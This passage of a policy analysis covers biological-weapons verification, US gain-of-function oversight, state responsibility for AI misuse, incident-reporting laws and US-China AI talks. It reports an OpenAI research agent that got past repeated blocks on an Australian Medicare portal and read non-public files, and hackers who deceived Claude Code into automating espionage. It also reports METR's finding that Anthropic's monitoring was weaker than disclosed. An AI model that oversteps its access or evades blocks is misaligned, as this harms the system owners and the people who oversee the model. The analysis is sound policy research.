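Six weeks later the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. Officials had built a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy, tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The government said the work was defensive and therefore legal. It had not mentioned these projects in its annual declarations, and a Russian analyst who discovered them could reasonably have suspected a weapons programme.

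### Negotiations since 2022

In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. It asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. According to Arms Control Today (2024), the accusations were among the events that led members of the Biological Weapons Convention to discuss verification again. In late 2022, they set up a working group to strengthen the convention.

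The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had 60 working days over four years. After its August 2026 session, it had five days left and had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the group's progress, because every member has to accept the whole report, and if one refuses, nobody is bound by the parts already agreed. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned wording about legally binding verification.

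Even a successful report would not create inspections. The members agree that a conference in 2027 should set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagree on whether every measure must be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes deep disagreement about trade: some states want easier access to biological materials, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the final session opened on 7 December with a warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance.

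### Using AI to check the ban

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

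Very little followed, as the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders describes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. It held a lunchtime event at which Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. DiNanno discussed verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

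AI could probably do some of the reading that nobody does now, such as comparing a state's declarations with its equipment purchases and its scientists' publications. Such a comparison might have revealed that a Soviet institute with thousands of staff published suspiciously little. But software cannot physically inspect a closed laboratory, and AI that reads a rival's records more closely may also uncover more of the rival's secrets. Russia would also want to know who had built and trained the system.

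Fluegel expects no technical breakthrough either, and advises diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening. That could mean offering American AI tools to poorer countries that struggle to prepare their declarations. This would be a sensible use of AI, but it would increase the number of declarations without making them more truthful.

### How the United States came to review its own scientists

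The domestic rules grew out of a dispute over bird flu. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American government funding, separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic.

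In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

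The board had intervened too late to have a good option. The viruses already existed, and Fouchier had described the experiment at a conference in September. The American government therefore began to look at projects earlier:

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies check projects that involve 15 dangerous agents and seven kinds of experiment |
| September 2014 | Universities with federal funding have to review such work too |
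| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | The pause ends, and the health department reviews the riskiest proposals before funding them |
| May 2024 | A new policy combines the earlier rules and covers more agents |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function" research and a replacement for the 2024 policy |
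| July 2026 | The replacement bans federal funding for seven categories of research |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Current US policy includes in the dangerous kind any work that could help a germ spread or evade the immune system. The government also refuses to fund the revival of extinct germs or the creation of "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from relying on a limited list of germs to considering the possible consequences of an experiment.

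Suppose a university team wants to find out which mutations would let a flu virus escape today's vaccines, so that manufacturers can prepare better ones. Its proposal would go through roughly these steps, which combine Huxiu's account with the one in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*:

1. The lead scientist checks whether the work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and lists the main staff and any foreign partners.
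2. The scientist and the university assess the risks and benefits before they apply for money.
3. If the project might fall under the ban, the funding agency sends it to a government review board that is separate from the agency.
4. The board makes a recommendation. If the work belongs to a banned category, the agency cannot fund it.
5. If the agency does fund it, the scientist has to keep checking whether the results have made the work more dangerous than expected.
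6. A team that breaks the rules can lose its grant and be ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The flu team wants to make vaccines, but it might fail at step 4 because a virus that escapes vaccines is better at evading immunity. The policy leaves room for essential medical products, so the board would have to decide whether to treat the project as vaccine development or as work that helps a virus evade immunity. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

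### Whether domestic rules reassured anyone abroad

It is hard to find a case in which one country's rules for its own biologists reassured a rival. Even President Richard Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme in 1969, a much larger step than any review board could take, met with disbelief. Alibek recalled that people in the Soviet programme thought the announcement was a trick.

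The American rules would not reassure a suspicious government. They are tied to federal funding, so they do not cover privately funded work, which officials have only promised to study. Some decisions have also been secret. In 2018 a federal panel approved further bird flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of this the next year from journalists. A rival would also have to rely on reviews by the government it suspects.

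COVID-19 was a much harder test of oversight. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Many virologists think the virus spread to people from animals at a market. Others suspect a laboratory accident, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology was subject to Chinese safety rules and, for part of its work, to the conditions of an American grant. Neither settled whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident. The US National Institutes of Health asked for the laboratory notebooks from the experiments it had funded and never received them. A World Health Organization team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but had difficulty getting raw data, and that July China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory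 audits. In June 2025 the organisation's expert group said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had withheld.

American openness worked little better in the other direction. The United States publishes its annual declarations, which cover the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Chinese officials still suggested the virus might have come from there and demanded an investigation. They may not have believed the accusation themselves, in which case no declaration could have prevented it.

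China's refusal to open its records is weaker evidence of a laboratory accident than many Americans assume. An analyst might put the chance of an accident at 30% and expect a guilty government always to withhold its records. If the government is habitually secretive and would withhold them 90% of the time even when innocent, its refusal should raise the estimate only to about 32%. If it normally opened its records and would withhold them only 10% of the time when innocent, the estimate should rise to about 81%. A secretive state's refusal therefore reveals little about whether an accident happened, but it also leaves the state unable to show that none did.

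The dispute has since reduced contact between the two countries' scientists. In his UN speech, Trump blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", and the July 2026 policy restricts research in countries such as China as well as dangerous experiments at home. The policy stops American money from funding risky work that the US government cannot supervise, but it also leaves American officials with fewer colleagues in Chinese laboratories who might tell them what is happening there.

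### What defenders of the declarations reply

Defenders of the BWC's declarations can accept most of this record, since their case does not depend on claiming that a form would have exposed Biopreparat. Guthrie makes the more modest argument that filling one in makes a government find out what is happening in its own country. Officials have to check that they know of every relevant laboratory, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to compare what they know.

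This benefit would be larger for AI, because ministers may know little about companies' unreleased models. If every developer had to file an annual report, the government would have a list of developers, a contact at each one and a reason to ask questions, even if no foreign state believed the reports.

Declarations also give other states specific claims to dispute. When Russia admitted the old Soviet programme in 1992, it described the programme on the form for past activities, and American and British officials could point to what was missing. A state that has never declared anything can more easily say that nobody asked. As the example about withheld records shows, other states learn more from a government's silence when it has long been open, which gives that government a reason to keep answering.

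The defenders' broadest claim is that the convention has worked. Guthrie argues that biological weapons spread less widely than many people had feared, and that the treaty was a major reason. It probably did help by making these weapons disreputable. But Lewis points out that they are also unpredictable, hard to use and liable to infect the attacker. Most governments therefore gave up little by renouncing them, just as the superpowers did by keeping warheads out of orbit. A government that stayed out of advanced AI would give up much more, so an unverified promise to stay out would be harder to keep.

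### From laboratories to data centres

The failure to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is a poor reason to give up on checking large AI training runs. A biological weapons project can fit into a building that looks like a brewery, whereas training a frontier AI model takes a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town uses. There are also far fewer such data centres than biology laboratories.

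AI resembles biological research much more closely once training is over. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and adapting it for a new purpose can take a small fraction of the original computing power. A secret team that adapted a stolen or openly available model for attacks on power grids would be almost as hard to find as a secret laboratory. If an agreement's checks began only after training, they would face the same problem that the biologists could not solve, so the strictest checks should apply during training.

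In AI, as in biology, the same research can serve defense or attack. A company that tests whether its model can break into computers has to develop realistic attacks, and safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to study how to detect deception. A rival who saw only the experiment could conclude that its purpose was hostile, as could a Russian analyst looking at the American germ factory. Declaring such projects and their purpose in advance would take little effort and would make a later discovery less alarming.

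The American method of controlling research through grants would hardly work for AI, because the leading companies do not depend on them. A government would have to use licences or legislation instead. Companies would probably object to foreign visitors as strongly as drug manufacturers did in the 1990s. They would have at least as much to lose, because a brief look at a training method might save a competitor months of work.

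Reviewing proposals is also less informative in AI than in biology. Fouchier could tell a review board which property he hoped to give the virus, but AI developers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have. A board that approved a training run would need to review it again during the run, so the requirement in step 5 to keep checking is the part most worth copying.

The two fields now overlap. In August 2026, according to Lewis, American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of government agencies will monitor such work, which the July policy does not forbid. Computer-designed viruses would strain the old system further, because researchers can do much of the work on computers before they enter a laboratory that a state would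 declare.

The Wuhan dispute also suggests a precaution for AI companies. Records are most convincing if their owner committed to them before anyone had a reason to change them. A developer could regularly deposit cryptographic fingerprints of its training and safety logs, like those in Harack's proposal, with a body both countries accept. If a model later caused harm abroad, the developer could open the relevant logs and prove it had not altered them since the deposit. It could still refuse, as the Wuhan institute did with its notebooks, unless its government had agreed beforehand that a refusal would carry a penalty.

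## Whether governments can answer for private developers and for misuse

To punish misuse of AI, a state has to detect the act, attribute it to somebody, find a rule that the act broke and then impose a consequence. Accountability fails if any of these four steps fails. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of wrongful acts would have consequences.

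Attribution is especially awkward with AI, because a company's model, or a stranger using it, can do harm abroad without any government's knowledge.

### When a state answers for what others do

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. These articles decide most disputes about whose conduct counts:

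| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, including regional governments | An intelligence service uses a model to enter a foreign network |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company with legal powers to run border checks uses AI to do so |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A contractor hacks a foreign ministry on an agency's orders |
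| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | A government endorses a private attack and keeps it going |

AI companies are normally private, so a victim would usually have to rely on Article 8, which is hard to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and arming the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened.

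By that standard, military contracts with American AI companies do not make the United States responsible for everything the companies' models do. Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work, which understandably worries foreign governments, but this general duty does not prove that an agency directed a particular operation. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, a state is automatically responsible for what its companies do in space.

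A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

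This duty of due diligence requires governments to take reasonable steps, but not to prevent every harm. If a government learned that AI agents in one of its data centres were attacking foreign hospitals, it would have to do what it reasonably could to stop them. A government might therefore prefer not to ask its companies too many questions. The Albanian case limits its ability to plead ignorance, since judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances. But inferring that a minister knew about one of a company's many training runs would be harder than inferring that Albania knew about mines in a strait it watched closely.

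Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but listed this among voluntary norms. The Netherlands considers the duty binding, while the United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support that view.

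The UN Security Council took a more direct approach to weapons of mass destruction with Resolution 1540. It adopted the resolution in 2004, soon after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. A state violates it by failing to pass or enforce the necessary laws, so a victim need not show that the state directed the non-state actor.

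Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI. It requires states to outlaw attempts by private groups to make biological weapons, whether a group learns how from a textbook or a chatbot. It is less clear whether states must also control the chatbot. The resolution's export rules apply to technology covered by relevant treaties, international arrangements or national control lists, so they would clearly apply to a general-purpose model only if one of these listed it.

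A UN Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could require states to license frontier developers and punish AI-enabled attacks on hospitals. But the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mainly collects national reports and has no inspectors. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also veto stronger measures. These members might agree more easily to keep AI-designed germs from terrorists than to restrict hacking tools that their own intelligence services use.

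### Spies with a commercial account

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. It described the activity two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. They automated 80–90% of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). They had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were carrying out legitimate tests. Only a few break-ins succeeded.

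Anthropic could detect the campaign because it controlled the computers running the model and could see the requests. The company closed the accounts, then warned victims and the authorities.

The public report attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not include technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could have compared with their own records. China's foreign ministry said it was unfamiliar with the details, objected to accusations made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking. A neutral government would have had to choose between the two accounts mainly by the reputation of each source.

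Even if Anthropic's label "state-sponsored" was accurate, it covers more than the conduct the law attributes to a state. An intelligence officer's hacking counts as the state's conduct under Article 4, and a contractor's counts under Article 8 if the contractor acted on an agency's instructions or under its control. But according to American prosecutors, some Chinese contractors have broken into networks on their own initiative and looked for a government buyer afterwards. A later purchase probably wouldn't make the break-in the state's act.

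It is also unclear which international rule the hackers broke. Most states spy, and no general rule of international law forbids espionage in peacetime. Governments disagree about whether secretly entering a foreign network violates sovereignty. Many countries' criminal laws do forbid such intrusions, but Beijing is unlikely to hand the hackers over for trial. The case that they broke international law would be much stronger if they had used their access to cause an explosion at a chemical plant.

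The clearest consequence for the hackers was losing their accounts, a mild penalty for people who can open new ones or switch to another model.

### An AI agent in an Australian government service

The second case had no hostile user. On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The model met repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the government agency Services Australia and found ways around them, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It read public and non-public files on the portal and wrote files to the server.

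The immediate harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes acting prime minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". He said that the files held aggregated statistics and that the agent had not accessed any individual's medical data. But an administrator who saw only the traces on the server might reasonably have suspected a spy. At the press conference, a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether a state was behind the incident.

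Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents that the government gave parliament. These are the Australian dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for public tip-offs | 83 |
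| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have learned of the incident | 92 |

If OpenAI had reported the incident within 72 hours of documenting it, Australia would have known almost four weeks earlier. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented it. OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Australia has not said it noticed the intrusion on its own.

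OpenAI's admission is therefore better evidence of candour than its disclosure in July, when the victim had already made the hack public. But OpenAI also decided which incidents were worth reporting. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes two further breaches, at a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department. OpenAI thought the activity in a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, looked like ordinary public access and did not meet its standard for disclosure. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data there.

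OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted that the company's models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for the company's response. OpenAI said the delay was because it had wanted to investigate and give a full account. That is understandable, but a victim can start protecting its systems with a partial account.

The admission settled which company was responsible, but it did not make the United States legally responsible. OpenAI is not a state organ, and nobody has shown that the US government ordered the research. A due diligence claim would also be weak, because nobody has shown that the government knew of the intrusion while it could still have stopped it. Australia dealt directly with OpenAI, which was easier because Australia and the United States are allies and the company wanted to keep working in Australia.

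The Australian government asked officials to find out whether anyone had committed an offence. Australia's basic computer-crime offence applies only to a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, and the researchers had asked it only for information about spending. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI itself had the required intention and knowledge. It would be simpler to punish a company for failing to take reasonable precautions. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that Australia is considering criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

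OpenAI did face some consequences. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the notice inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident.

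The review's 18 recommendations include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Australia accepted them all on 10 November, but this did not create a reporting duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Australia also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

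Australia has influence over OpenAI partly because it has something the company wants. The Straits Times notes that the country's land and renewable energy make it attractive for data centres, and the review recommends encouraging AI companies to do research there to increase the government's leverage. China has much less of this leverage because OpenAI does not offer its services there. If the same agent had entered a Chinese health portal, the Chinese government would probably have had to complain to the US government, which has no general legal duty to answer for OpenAI.

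### What developers must report, and to whom

Several governments already require reports from AI developers. The main incident rules in late 2026 are:

| Rules | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
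| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
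| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, which include online AI services | Cyberspace authorities and sometimes the police | One to four hours for serious incidents |

These rules also produce information about models that have caused no harm. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A rival government would probably value these summaries most, but California keeps them confidential.

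The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused in 2025 but must still comply with the act.

China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to assess their security before offering them to the public. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but not the assessments. These rules do not cover a laboratory that uses its model only internally. Another Chinese rule forbids companies to share information about undisclosed software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier, so a Chinese laboratory might need official permission before warning a foreign government about a dangerous flaw.

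Foreign governments can read whatever developers publish, but none of these rules gives them a right to the confidential reports. California may pass incident reports to the American federal government. The EU act allows officials to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so an ally could arrange access, though a rival could not count on doing so.

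Much of the public material is also too vague to be reassuring. In the summary of training data that the EU requires for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it worked with third parties to obtain data from a "diverse set of domains and contexts". A foreign analyst could not tell from this whether the data included weapons research. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it uses incident reports to help identify risks, but this description of its own practice proves little about whether the practice works.

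The public statements still have some value as signals. California forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore risks a fine if it lies, though California's maximum is small for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A foreign government would also have to believe that American or European officials would catch and punish the lie.

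None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Most of California's incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the Medicare agent got around an Australian website's blocks. New York's rules are similar. The EU's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and this model was internal. Even if one of these rules had applied, the report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and the rule would not have required anyone to tell the victim in Canberra.

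Reports to local officials could nevertheless strengthen a due diligence claim. Under Article 4, California's Office of Emergency Services is an organ of the United States, like any federal agency. If a company told the office that AI agents were still attacking a foreign network, the United States would find it harder to argue that it did not know. Some officials may see this as a reason not to ask for more reports, but it also gives other governments a good reason to support such reporting laws abroad.

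OpenAI said in September that it was preparing its own framework for reporting incidents in which its models misbehave. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. Greg Casar, an American congressman, had called in July for compulsory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation, according to The National (2026). Compulsory disclosure would help with reporting delays like those in the Medicare case, but the law would also have to require notice to the affected government.

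### What a public report can leave out

Readers can compare Anthropic's public risk report for July 2026 with an outside review of the fuller version, which is unusual. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In its review of that section, published on 20 October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

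METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if everything in the report was true. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

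An outside reviewer can correct this impression without publishing the examples, so METR's review is more useful to a foreign government than another statement by Anthropic would be. But METR is an American organisation that depends on companies for access, and Beijing has not agreed to trust it. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The low rating rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so a more capable model will need a new review.

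### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could close the spies' accounts, but a developer cannot cut off users this way once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer does not see their requests and cannot recall the copies if it later finds a dangerous flaw. Users can also remove many safeguards with modest additional training.

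Suppose a criminal group in one country runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented computers in a second country to attack a hospital in a third. The hospital has to detect the attack itself, because no AI company is monitoring how the group uses the model. Investigators who identify the model learn almost nothing about the attacker, since thousands of people may have copies of it. China would not be responsible merely because a Chinese company published the model. The state where the computers are might have to act once it knew about the attack, and the criminals' home state should prosecute them.

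Before release, the developer's government could require tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and block its release if the results are bad. The EU already applies its systemic-risk duties to open models. Other governments can regulate companies that host the model on their territory, but can do little about private copies.

Open weights have a large advantage for a suspicious rival state, which can test the model without relying on the developer's report or an inspector. It could check whether the model helps with a particular attack and repeat the test as often as it liked. But it would learn nothing about the company's unreleased models, and once the weights are published, nobody can control how the model is used.

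The copying dispute between American and Chinese companies complicates the question of who is responsible for misuse. If a developer builds an open model partly from the answers of another company's model, the original company may have contributed to the new model's abilities without any chance to test it or refuse its release. It would be unreasonable to hold that company's government responsible for later misuse.

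### Whether public blame helps

When courts cannot act, a government can still publicly accuse another state. Supporters think that accusations gradually establish what states consider unacceptable, and *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), by Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, argues that accusations about cyberattacks can help create norms and even law. Accused governments usually deny the act and say they oppose hacking, as China did in the Claude case, and in doing so they at least concede that hacking needs a denial.

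Critics think public accusations make cooperation harder and rarely change conduct. The accused government cannot easily admit the act without looking weak, and may punish the accuser by ending talks.

Relations between the United States and China from 2014 to 2018 give some support to both sides. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The next year the United States prepared sanctions, and China sent a senior delegation to negotiate shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit. In September 2015 the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies' benefit.

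The security company FireEye counted 60 successful break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The fall began in 2014, before the promise. China was also reorganising its military, and the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Public blame probably contributed to a temporary improvement, but so, to a large extent, did the threat of sanctions and a summit that both leaders wanted to go well.

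Russia is a less encouraging case, because a government prepared to start a war will accept being publicly blamed for a cyberattack. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world from Ukraine the previous year. The United States then imposed sanctions. Four years later, as Russia invaded Ukraine, it disabled parts of a commercial satellite network used by Ukrainian forces, according to the EU, Britain and the United States.

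China now makes accusations too. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA, accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games, and offered a reward for help in catching them. This could equally mean that the two countries are converging on a rule against such attacks or that each has adopted a convenient way to embarrass the other. Agreed standards of evidence would help to distinguish between these possibilities. The UN experts of 2015 said that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, but did not specify how much proof to provide or who should judge it.

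Broad accusations seem especially unlikely to build a norm. In October 2026 Australia's cyber agency said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%. This information is useful for protecting computers, but it does not specify which act an accused government should explain, or show other states which conduct Australia considers illegal.

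After an AI incident, the victim state should usually begin by privately asking the other government for an explanation, with enough technical evidence for it to investigate and a short deadline for an answer. If the incident was an accident like the Medicare one, the other government could then explain it before either side took a public position. If no answer came, the victim could publish the evidence and name the rule it thought the other state had broken. A private request would give attackers some warning, so a victim under continuing attack would have to protect its systems before sending one.

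Sanctions could give the accusation consequences, but a government has to be willing to accept the harm they may do to its own interests. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a huge campaign of spying on telephone networks, because it wanted to protect a trade truce. The truce may well have mattered more than the sanctions, but a state considering an AI-enabled attack would have reason to expect that its victim might make the same choice.

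## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2024, and in September 2026 their presidents agreed that the two governments should warn each other about AI incidents. These talks test the three views about trust. Those who think small steps build on each other would expect each round to make the next disclosure a little easier. Advocates of verification would expect friendly statements that neither side can check. Those who rely on strength would expect Beijing to keep talking no matter how hard Washington presses its advantage.

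### From Geneva to Washington

The first official meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced very little. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found hardly any consensus and no concrete result in China's own account. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the dialogue largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, and put the foreign ministry in charge rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions.

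That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, this was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The promise was easy to make because neither government had proposed letting a machine decide, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in such systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to agree on red lines. They might, for example, allow software that sorts satellite images but forbid software that recommends a launch.

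The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society notes that the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the talks disappeared too. This is a problem for the step-by-step view, because although the first step led to a second within six months, an election in one country was then enough to stop the process for a year and a half.

Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's list of outcomes from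 the next summit does not include the protocol. The protocol may be a difficult subject for Beijing because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including non-state actors.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues. Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House, and both governments then announced they would create the system.

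China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators now lead them. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But a trade dispute could now interrupt talks about AI risks such as escaped agents.

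### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of the September agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

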